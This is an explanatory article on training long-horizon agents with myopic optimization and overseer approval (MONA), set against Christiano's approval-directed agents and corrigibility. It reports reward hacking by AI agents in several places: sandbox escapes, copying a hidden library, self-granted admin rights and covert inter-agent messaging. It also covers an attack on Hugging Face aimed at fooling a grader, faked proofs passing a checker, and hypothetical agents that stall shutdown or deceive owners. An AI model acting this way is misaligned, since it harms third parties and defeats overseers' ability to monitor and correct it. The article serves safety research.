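# Myopic Optimization with Approval: Training Long-Horizon Agents Without Rewarding Them for Outcomes

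## Why long tasks are hard to judge by their results

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. On a long task, the score is usually based on the result. This works when results arrive soon and aren't misleading, but the results of much valuable work are slow to arrive or misleading. Myopic optimization with approval is a family of training methods for such work. An overseer (a person, a team or another model) scores each step by how promising it looks for the rest of the task, and later scores do not reinforce earlier steps. The best-developed version is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It grew out of a 2014 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for agents that act on their overseer's approval.

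### Learning to run a business for a year

Running a small business is one example of a long task, and Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates it. A language model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model is told that only its final bank balance counts. Although the benchmark only evaluates models, a developer could train an agent in much the same setting.

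The model is then the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A *step* is one action, such as sending an email or changing a price, and it ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives. The *reward* is a number that the training process issues, here perhaps the day's profit. The whole year is one *episode*, and the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the episode is the *return*. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, in which later rewards may count for less:

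return from step t = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … up to the last step

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each time step is one day and γ is 0.99, a $100 profit 300 days away adds about $4.90 to today's return. If γ is 1, it adds the full $100, and if γ is 0, it adds nothing, because only the immediate reward counts.

Suppose that on the third day the agent emails a supplier and negotiates a lower price for soft drinks. The reward that day is low because the agent has just paid for an order, and the savings arrive over the rest of the year. Ordinary RL has to credit those savings to the email. In the simplest methods, the trainer waits for the year to end, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and shifts the policy toward actions that preceded an unusually high total. Other methods estimate a *value* for each situation, which is the return the agent can expect from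 then on. They repeatedly update each day's value to that day's reward plus γ times the next day's value. A profitable December raises the estimate for late November, which raises the estimate for the week before, and after enough repetitions the effect reaches the third day.

The agent learned that bargaining leads to more reward without anyone having to tell it so, or even understand why. Much of RL's power comes from agents' ability to learn this way. The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps ahead whose rewards can reinforce the current action. In ordinary RL, it extends to the end of the episode.

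But a good year reinforces the agent's blunders along with its good decisions, and only many more years can separate them. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem. As Pignatelli and colleagues describe it, feedback on most real decisions is late, noisy and gives little indication of its cause, so luck is hard to tell from skill. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard from autumn 2026 shows this noise. Over five runs each, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181. Five simulated years per model are not enough to determine which runs the business better.

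The final balance is also little help in working out what to fix. The leader, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515, while Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The agent fell about $47,000 short of that estimate, and the balance doesn't show where in those thousands of messages it went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that run vending operations, similarly says of testing that "terminal outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail".

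### Late outcomes and opaque outcomes

Two different things can go wrong with an outcome as a training signal, and they call for different remedies.

The result of a long task can come too late. A real shop produces one year-end balance per year, and training needs a great many. Simulation shortens the wait, but each result still takes a lot of computation. A single run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 60 to 100 million output tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates how little an agent can learn from such episodes. A task that ends in plain success or failure yields at most one bit of information, and that much only when the agent succeeds about half the time. For projects that last a month, this means "one bit of learning per month," as the writer Steve Newman puts it in a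 remark the essay quotes. An episode of a million tokens yields at most a millionth of a bit per token, whereas pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies around three bits per token even near its end.

This argument sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a result, and graded scores raise that limit. A bank balance is a number rather than a yes or no, so it could carry more than one bit, although according to the essay a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits. RL has also worked very well on long chains of reasoning despite this limit, so the drawback of late feedback is sometimes tolerable.

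Measuring results sooner also causes problems. In December 2026, Andon Labs released *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each ran five real businesses with $1,000 of capital per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven sales and lost about $203 per business. No model had to cheat to produce this ranking, because the surest way to a good profit figure over 77 hours is to spend very little. Training that rewarded models for that figure would reinforce spending very little.

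For some tasks, waiting for the results and simulating them are both impractical. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organization that built AI tools for reasoning, lists decades-long forecasts, public policy and institutional planning as examples. Ought wrote that gathering outcome data for these is "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

Even an outcome that arrives on time can be opaque, either because the overseer cannot tell whether it is good or because the agent has influenced how it looks. A healthy balance in December may depend on bills the agent has left unpaid, or on customers it has cheated who will not return. If the agent also keeps the books, the reported balance may be false. The training process measures the *observed reward*, while the designer wants the *ground-truth reward*. When an outcome is opaque, the two can differ without anyone noticing.

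More data helps with lateness, because luck averages out over enough episodes. It does not help with opacity and probably makes it worse, because each round of training makes the agent better at raising the observed reward in whatever way is easiest. Ought worries that for capable enough systems, the easiest way will eventually be to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

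*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines *reward hacking* as behavior that earns high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. It then classifies reward hacking by the number of steps it needs.

*Single-step reward hacking* is a single undesired action that receives a high reward. Suppose the agent sends the shop's owner a monthly summary, and the owner grades it right after reading it. If the agent leaves out an unpaid bill, the month looks better than it was, so the owner gives the summary a higher grade.

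*Multi-step reward hacking* gets a high return through at least two steps, all of them necessary. For example, in March the agent suggests that the owner stop logging in to the bank and check sales in a spreadsheet the agent will maintain, and the owner agrees. In November the agent enters sales that never happened. The spreadsheet alone earned the agent nothing, but without it the owner could have seen from the bank statement that the sales were invented.

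The division depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step where a reward arrives or where the environment gives a response that the agent could take into account. Writing a long email is one step, and reading and answering the reply begins another. Designers have some freedom in deciding where steps end, and they can misuse it. If the owner graded the agent once a year, on a plan it carried out with no feedback in between, the spreadsheet fraud would count as a single-step hack but be no easier to spot.

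If steps are of a sensible size, there are good reasons to expect multi-step reward hacking to be harder to catch than the single-step kind. One is that there are far more multi-step plans. If the agent has 20 options at each step, there are 20 plans of one step and about ten trillion plans of ten. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, told Filan (2025), in episode *43* of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a model has less "attack surface" in one step than in ten, borrowing a term from computer security. The count overstates the difference somewhat, since a single step can also hide a lot (a forty-page contract is one action). Farquhar and colleagues only hypothesize that a chain of steps with responses in between is harder to evaluate than a single step of the same total length.

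Early steps in a long task can undermine the evaluation of later ones, which is a worse problem than the large number of options. In the spreadsheet example, the agent disabled the means of checking in March, so by November the owner can check every entry carefully and find nothing wrong. A single action can't undermine its own evaluation this way if the overseer's checks were working when it began.

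Long chains can also lead to situations that are unfamiliar to every overseer. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A move that people don't understand is harmless in Go because the rules define winning perfectly. Where the reward may be flawed, such a move could be a discovery or a hack that works only because the situation is so strange that the reward no longer tracks anything the designer cares about. Lindner adds that people in unfamiliar situations tend to rely more on the numerical score and less on their own understanding, which is the opposite of what they should do if the score is what has failed.

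Developers today mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behavior. Farquhar and colleagues think this is reasonable for now, but it depends on someone noticing. They imagine that developers train an agent to make money using a computer, and it learns to send ransomware by email. A routine scan of outgoing code catches it. If the developers then add the scanner to the reward and continue ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scan misses it, and training will have removed the evidence that alerted them. Outside the laboratory, long tasks have already produced cases of reward hacking over many steps. The claim that such hacks are harder to detect than single-step ones still rests mainly on arguments like these, and its proponents call it an intuition or a pragmatic case.

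### Foresight in place of hindsight

The remedy is to prevent later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Training instead rewards each step for how much the overseer expects it to help with the rest of the task, before anyone has seen the outcome.

*Myopic optimization* trains an agent at each step only on the reward for that step. MONA adds an *approval reward*, the overseer's forward-looking score, to whatever immediate reward the step earns. An agent trained this way can still act with the future in mind. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two sources of foresight. An agent can get it from optimization, as rewards flow back from the end of the episode, or from the reward itself, because the overseer thought ahead when scoring. Ought had drawn a similar contrast using the example of an AI that advises on business decisions. A developer can train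 it on eventual returns, so that it learns what looks good in hindsight, or on what a well-equipped human supervisor judges in advance to be good.

The shop owner no longer has to wait until December, so the late outcome is no longer an obstacle. The spreadsheet plan also loses its advantage. In March the owner scores the suggestion by what it seems likely to contribute to the business, which is not much, and doesn't need to suspect fraud to score it low. Any reward from the false entries in November doesn't reinforce the March suggestion. But if the owner is lazy and likes the suggestion, approval will still reinforce it. The doctored monthly summary is rewarded as much as before, because it never needed a second step. The bargaining email from the third day now earns credit only if the owner sees the point of it.

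How much it helps to train agents on approval instead of outcomes is partly an empirical question. The evidence comes from observed incidents, conceptual arguments, proofs about idealized agents, controlled experiments with small tasks, and experience with chatbots that companies have trained on their users' approval. These kinds of evidence are best considered separately. An incident can show that ordinary training goes wrong without showing that approval would have prevented it, and a proof about incentives doesn't establish what goals a trained network will have.

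## Observed cases of reward hacking across many steps

Some of the most detailed public evidence of multi-step reward hacking in real agents comes from OpenAI, which searched its own training records after a security incident in July 2026. In that incident, agents in an internal test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers both the break-in and what the models involved had done earlier in training. The training records matter more for judging myopic optimization, because the method changes which rewards reinforce which actions, and rewards shape a policy only during training. It can affect behavior in a later test only through the habits that training leaves behind.

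### Hacks that earned reward in training

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored. It used the flaw to reach the original library, copied the library into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

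This fits the definition of multi-step reward hacking because breaking into the storage area earned no reward by itself, but without it the agent would have had no original to copy. In the vending machine example, the invented sales likewise depended on the earlier switch to a spreadsheet.

This trick plausibly became a habit partly because, in ordinary RL, the reward for the finished submission reinforces the actions that led up to it, including the break-in. OpenAI says that the reward did reinforce the behavior. Under myopic optimization, the reward for the break-in would have depended only on an overseer's judgment of it at the time. An agent that happened to find the original within reach would still have been rewarded for copying it, because the submission would have kept its own reward.

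However, the reward doesn't explain the first break-in. Training can only reinforce what an agent already does occasionally, so some agent had to think of the trick before being rewarded for it. Myopic training would not have stopped that agent, and at best would have kept the trick from becoming more common.

Another training task told an agent to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set the post's "updated" time to a particular value, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrative rights, used this to give itself the same rights, and then changed the time. The hack again required several steps in combination, and the agent also received a positive reward.

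It is less clear whether this was reward hacking. The post ended up with the time the instruction asked for, so an outcome check would find nothing wrong. A designer would reject the method, though, and OpenAI treats the case as out-of-scope probing, which is related to reward hacking. An overseer who scores individual steps can object to a bad method even when the outcome is fine. But that advantage comes from looking at the steps, so a developer could get some of it by adding penalties for bad steps to ordinary RL, without shortening the optimization horizon.

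These two cases are more elaborate than most. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of the cheating it sees consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Even that can meet the definition, since the agent must both find the answer and submit it, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how serious a hack is. It is also unclear what an overseer should approve in these cases, because a good agent often should look things up, and OpenAI says the boundary between legitimate lookups and cheating is difficult to draw in training.

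### Did the reward cause the habit?

OpenAI's researchers reviewed millions of transcripts from training and evaluation, including the agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on. OpenAI says that training reinforced this behavior, which "may have contributed" to the model's later conduct.

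We would expect probing to increase if reward was teaching agents to do it. But agents also get better at finding weaknesses as they become more capable, and a batch of broken tasks would give them more reason to look. OpenAI notes that probing was particularly common when the expected tools or internet access weren't working. The rising rate and the known rewards make backward credit a likely cause, but they don't measure how much of the increase it explains.

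The same records bear on whether multi-step hacks are harder to catch. OpenAI identified these hacks only while investigating the July incident, after training had already reinforced them. Some agents tried to erase or alter their outputs so that an automated grader wouldn't realize they had cheated, but OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about this in their chains of thought. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of such reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs. The hacks may therefore have gone unnoticed mainly because of this gap in monitoring, rather than because they were hard to detect.

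Messages between agents are harder to explain by reward. In May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a request in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, using the store as a message board. In a later review of a training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant while more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

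An agent that asks for help can benefit within its own episode. It posts a request, reads the reply and submits a better answer, and ordinary RL then reinforces the request. The agent that replies gets nothing from this. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful. If that training rewarded helpers for the team's result, then credit from later rewards contributed indirectly, through that earlier training. If it rewarded helpfulness directly, a shorter horizon would have changed little.

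### The July 2026 attack

The test that led to the break-in was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The grader gave credit for the correct flag. This was an evaluation, so the agents were not being trained on its rewards as they worked.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what happened, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at the company and about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined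 the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which let them compute the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that the grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they set out to learn how the grader worked in order to fake a legitimate solution.

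The attack grew out of this search. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the grader's code or information about the grader, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. Understanding the grader appeared to be the main motive for about 60%. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail and warn that their analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about.

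The grader made no such check, so an agent could have submitted its computed flag and received full marks. OpenAI writes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score."

The attack is an odd fit for the definition of reward hacking, which requires high reward, because it earned none. The hack that would have worked was fairly short: learn how the flags are made, compute one and submit it. The agents' longer plan was an attempt at multi-step reward hacking against a grader they wrongly believed existed. Against such a grader, they would have needed at least two steps, because neither a correct flag nor a faked history would have worked without the other. The attack still did real damage, which a count of successful reward hacks would miss.

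The agents also divided the plan among themselves. One found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them. It later discovered how to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and a different agent ran its own commands there. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to the shared package store, then took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The definition of a multi-step hack assumes one agent carries out all the steps, but these later agents started from a position that others had spent days reaching. Fewer forbidden steps remained, and an overseer watching only their work would have seen only the last steps of the hack.

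### Planned on the spot

Some of the agents' behavior can't have been aimed at their own later rewards, because no later rewards were left. To study the grader, agents that were about to submit set up small scripts that would report to the board while the grader was running, after the agent itself had been shut down. A faulty script could make the agent fail its own task. Wijk and colleagues count 351 messages related to these scripts, and one experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. Other agents ran tests that were almost certain to ruin their own chances, because others on the board wanted the results.

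The agents gave their reasons as they worked. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and one dismissed the objection with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its coding product.

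So the immediate cause was planning within the episode by agents that believed they couldn't solve their task honestly, but the disposition came from training. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and an earlier message board and unauthorized internet access were available during part of that training. The independent investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so the only evidence on this point is OpenAI's own review.

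Myopic training might have weakened that disposition by not reinforcing the early steps of successful cheats, but it would not have removed the ability to plan. An agent trained with MONA is supposed to look ahead, and nothing in the method prevents it from working out a long plan when a task seems impossible. Whether it would carry out such a plan depends on the goals it has learned, which the reward scheme influences but does not fully determine.

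The way OpenAI detected this behavior raises doubts about any scheme that relies on people judging individual steps. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the store went down on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. Responders fixed the weaknesses, and tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

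People saw several of the steps but didn't grasp what they added up to. This supports the idea that a chain of steps is harder to judge than each step alone, but people also let the individual steps go ahead. The comparison with approval is imperfect because these responders were deciding whether to halt an experiment. An overseer asked whether scanning the network helps with the assigned task might well have given it a low score, and giving a low score is much less disruptive than halting a test.

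### Cheating by imitation

Once one agent has found a hack, others may need only a single step to use it. The technology news site tbreak summarizes a September 2026 preprint about a group of 100 AI research agents working on problems that an automated grader checked. In the first documented run, the agents solved 37 problems genuinely before one of them found a way to get fake proofs past the grader. The exploit spread through the group's shared knowledge library, and with its help the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

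Discovering the exploit may have taken many steps, but for an agent that read about it in the library, submitting a fake proof was probably close to a single-step hack. Preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps doesn't address that hack, because the fake proof earns its reward immediately. The exploit also needed no training to spread, because the agents could read what others had written.

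About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They audited the fakes, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but had no tools to enforce those checks. In the July incident, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none that did so.

Selection may explain the difference in whistleblowing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to discover the July message board unless already looking for ways to cheat. The agents there may have been easy to persuade because the board justified what they were already doing. If so, it is hard to say how much the board corrupted its readers and how much it gathered agents that were already cheating. The models and tasks also differed between the two cases,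 which may also explain the difference.

### The 2025 judgment that MONA was not yet needed

When the MONA paper came out in early 2025, its co-author Rohin Shah wrote that there was little serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind, and that developers therefore probably shouldn't use the method yet. MONA gives up some observed reward, which isn't worthwhile if the reward is mostly sound. Shah and colleagues thought it would become worthwhile for systems far more capable than people.

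The factual part of this judgment is out of date, at least for the most capable research models. By mid-2026, an agent had broken into its own test environment and earned reward for it, and other agents had learned in training to pass one another forbidden information. Persistence, skill at finding security flaws, and environments too large for anyone to check thoroughly seem to have been enough, without the models being superhuman in every respect.

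Whether developers should now adopt MONA is a separate question. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and several factors that contributed to the July attack have more direct remedies. Developers can remove impossible tasks, give agents an acceptable way to stop, properly isolate the agents' computers and read the transcripts. OpenAI's plans for RL include reward models that penalize misaligned behavior, wider coverage of harmful actions, and thresholds for interrupting a training run. These measures change what the reward penalizes but not how far back it reinforces an agent's earlier actions.

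Farquhar and colleagues considered that approach reasonable as long as someone notices the bad behavior. In their ransomware example, it could fail if developers put the alarm into the reward, because the agent may then learn to avoid setting it off. OpenAI lists its new reward models separately from the chain-of-thought monitors that alert staff. Keeping them separate should help, although an agent that learns to satisfy a reward model may also get better at evading a similar monitor.

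These incidents make the problem that MONA addresses much less hypothetical than it was in early 2025. They are weaker evidence that MONA solves it, because every hack here came from agents whose training differed from MONA in many ways, and some of the worst behavior began with reasoning that no reward had directly taught. To test MONA, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same tasks with the same feedback, letting later rewards reinforce earlier steps in only one run.

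## The argument for approval-directed agents and their corrigibility

The agents in the July attack were good at planning, and the damage came from the goals they planned for. *Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) addresses that part of the problem. It describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The proposal mostly leaves open how to train such an agent. MONA, which came a decade later, is one way to train something like it.

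An agent that chooses this way is an *approval-directed agent*. A goal-directed agent ranks actions by how much they advance some result. Suppose the agent running the vending machine has to choose between two suppliers. A goal-directed agent would compare the December balance it expects from each, while an approval-directed agent would compare what the owner would think of each choice after looking into it properly. Usually both pick the same supplier, because an owner who wants a healthy balance approves of whatever seems likely to produce one. They differ when the agent sees a way to raise the balance that the owner would reject or couldn't understand.

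### Foresight from the overseer

Relying on Hugh's approval limits Arthur's ability. In chess, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh would think are good, even when a good chess program would find better ones. An action has to look good to both of them, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than those the weaker of the two could make. Experiments can measure how much this reduces performance on particular tasks.

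The limit is less strict than it sounds, because for most actions Arthur only predicts the rating Hugh would give. The imagined Hugh can have powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and he can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a second. He can also judge much smaller decisions. Instead of rating a chess move, he might rate Arthur's choice of which lines of play to examine next, and many sensible small choices could add up to better chess than Hugh's own. Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to oversee a more capable successor.

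Christiano lists hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, whereas MONA's overseer scores each step before seeing the outcome. If Hugh waits for the results, an action that changes Hugh can also change its own rating. Christiano noticed this problem in a version where Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards. His essay *In defense of maximization* describes a safer arrangement, in which the overseer reviews a small fraction of actions before the agent takes them, and the agent chooses every action as if it might come up for review. An action's effects on the world then can't influence its rating, but the description that the overseer reads still can.

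### What the overseer has to judge

To give a powerful agent a safe goal, someone has to specify which futures are good, including futures very different from the present. An overseer who judged outcomes directly would in principle have to evaluate the whole future of the universe. Judging an action is much easier. Christiano later illustrated this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the agent knows, rather than find out where it is. That is still hard if the agent knows a great deal that the overseer doesn't.

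Even a well-informed overseer has to choose ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can avoid this by rating the decision on what Arthur knew at the time, or by making the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing scores 1, a fatal one −1,000 and stopping 0, the expected rating of crossing is about −9, and Arthur stops.

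Christiano also expects mistakes to do less harm in approval-directed agents. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur to become lackadaisical rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Developers also don't have to decide in advance how an agent should reason about every strange situation, because in each one it can do whatever Hugh would approve of then.

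Christiano later used the term *act-based agents* for a wider group that includes approval-directed agents, agents that imitate what the user would do, and agents that learn the user's preferences about the task at hand. All of them act on short-term preferences. A chess player may want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game and to live a fulfilling life, and an act-based agent acts on the shorter-term preferences in that list. The boundary is vague. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects criticisms of the idea, along with Christiano's admission that it is "not entirely clear what the key difference is" between these agents and traditional rational ones.

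### From approval to corrigibility

*Corrigibility* is the disposition to accept correction, stay honest with overseers and not resist being changed or switched off. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word broadly, for an agent that also helps people find out whether they built the right AI and stay in control of their resources. He argues that an act-based agent will have this disposition if its overseer wants it to. For an approval-directed agent, the argument runs as follows:

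1. The agent takes the action that its overseer would rate highest on reflection.
2. On reflection, the overseer would rate deception and resistance to shutdown below honesty and compliance.
3. The agent can predict these ratings, at least in clear cases.
4. Therefore, the agent will be honest and allow itself to be switched off, without a separate rule telling it to.

Suppose the shop's owner decides in November to switch the agent off. An agent that maximizes only the December balance has a reason to stall, because it can't earn anything once it is off. To prevent this, its designers would need to add a special rule or balance its incentives so that it is indifferent to being switched off. An approval-directed agent compares stalling with shutting down and predicts that the owner would rate stalling lower. In Christiano's account, it turns off "because that's what the overseer prefers."

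An agent could also accept correction because it shares the owner's long-term goals and trusts the owner's judgment about how to reach them. Christiano thinks this is fragile, since even a slight difference in goals could make the agent and the owner adversaries. An approval-directed agent can be wrong about the owner's long-term goals and still know that the owner wants the off switch to work.

Christiano further argues that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of Hugh's preferences can still predict that Hugh would want the picture improved, so it will help him correct it and build successors that understand him better. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" because developers only have to get close enough to corrigibility for the agent to help them with the rest. He admits that this is a simplification and that some small errors would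 lead out of the basin.

Some of those errors are much harder to correct than others. The owner can tell the agent if it is wrong about which drinks to stock, but an agent that is wrong about whether the owner minds being misled has lost part of the disposition that was supposed to make correction possible. Ratings of its actions may not reveal this, because an honest agent and one waiting for a safe opportunity to lie can behave identically for a long time.

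### Judging a plan before it changes the judge

An agent can benefit from deception when its actions are judged afterwards. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) compares two wireheading problems to explain how approval-directed agents might avoid this. In *wireheading*, an agent takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of doing its task.

An agent that picks whatever plan maximizes its predicted future reward has an incentive to edit the program that calculates the reward, if it can. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because a change of design removes the incentive. The agent should evaluate each predicted future with its current program. High scores from an edited program then don't count, so the agent gains nothing by tampering.

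This doesn't help if the program measures how satisfied some person is, because the agent can manipulate the person. Demski calls that the hard problem. Approval-directed agents apply a similar solution to it, with the person taking the place of the program. When the agent considers persuading the owner to stop checking the bank, only the owner's current opinion counts, even if the owner might be delighted with the arrangement once persuaded. In ordinary RL, the persuaded owner's later rewards can reinforce the persuasion.

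Demski's comparison is appealing because it replaces a long list of prohibitions with one change in design. A developer can punish an agent for each known way of manipulating its reward, but a more capable agent will find ways that aren't on the list. Demski adds that approval-directed agents have their own problems. Someone has to trust the learned model of human evaluation, and the agents have to compete with systems that have the advantage of planning ahead.

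### Pride as a human example

Christiano hoped to build these agents by *iterated amplification and distillation*. In this process, a person working with several copies of an AI makes better judgments than either could alone, developers train a new AI on those judgments, and the cycle repeats. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doesn't expect such algorithms to work very well. But in March 2026 he argued that the idea of approval-directed agents is worth keeping without them, because human pride works in a similar way.

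In Byrnes's example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could perhaps win it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick would impress Hugh later, but Alex also imagines how appalled Hugh would be by the plan now, so the plan feels bad as soon as Alex considers it. Other motives may still outweigh this feeling, but it discourages Alex from deceiving Hugh.

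If this account of pride is right, an intelligent mind can be guided by what an imagined judge thinks of its present plans. This is useful evidence that approval direction is possible. But Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns the way a brain does, so we can't infer from his example whether a language model trained on ratings would acquire anything like pride.

It also leaves both of Demski's problems unsolved, as Byrnes acknowledges. A person considers several plans a second, and useful AI labor might require billions or trillions of evaluations. No human can do that many, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and it is unclear what happens when the stand-in's judgments differ from the overseer's. The stand-in also has only the overseer's knowledge. If an agent designing new nanotechnology proposes investigating a physical effect that no human has heard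 of, the stand-in can't judge whether that is a good idea.

Pride may also not survive a large difference in power. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents an argument about this between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people stay honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, whereas a superintelligent AI could devise lies with no realistic chance of discovery. The pessimist adds that an AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist answers that people also try to live up to the standards of figures they cannot brainwash, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. The pessimist replies that people do start behaving badly when they lack social contact or hold unchecked power over others.

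Byrnes reports going back and forth for a long time on whether this is a real problem. It matters less for agents that people can still catch. Another worry in the same notes applies sooner. To be useful, an agent may need both pride and a desire for long-term results, and the desire for results may gradually override the pride.

### Is the highest-rated action safe?

An approval-directed agent still maximizes something. Arthur chooses the action with the highest expected rating from Hugh, which mathematicians call the *argmax* of that rating. Critics therefore suspect that the proposal recreates the goal-directed agent, with approval as its goal.

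Christiano raised this worry himself. The highest-rated action might be one that Hugh misunderstands and so expects impossibly good results from. Or the action might come with an argument that exploits his weaknesses. In an extreme case, viewing the proposed action could compromise his computer and give the agent control of the ratings.

The danger grows as the agent searches more thoroughly. Suppose one in a million possible emails would trick the shop's owner into giving it a perfect score. An agent that drafts ten emails at random and sends the best has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of drafting such an email. If it searches through ten million, it will find about ten and will probably send one of them.

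Christiano offers several replies in *In defense of maximization*. Hugh rates actions rather than consequences, which limits the ways his ratings can go wrong. He can ask another AI of comparable ability to point out what is misleading about a proposal, or have two agents with rival proposals argue in front of him. He can also use slightly weaker AIs beforehand to look for flaws in the rating process. These defenses are plausible, but they require assistants that are honest and able to find the problem. Christiano later dropped a related safeguard, in which a slightly weaker AI screened the proposals, because the stronger systems might covertly communicate with that AI.

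Christiano's most ambitious reply is that Hugh's approval could also guide the agent's thinking. Arthur would choose each calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for ways to fool him. But predicting Hugh's approval takes calculation too, so to avoid an infinite regress, the agent has to follow simple routines at some level. Christiano thought in 2014 that the most important question for further research was whether an intelligent agent could work this way without developing internal goals. It's possible to train an agent on ratings of its actions without solving this problem, but much of the argmax objection still applies until someone does.

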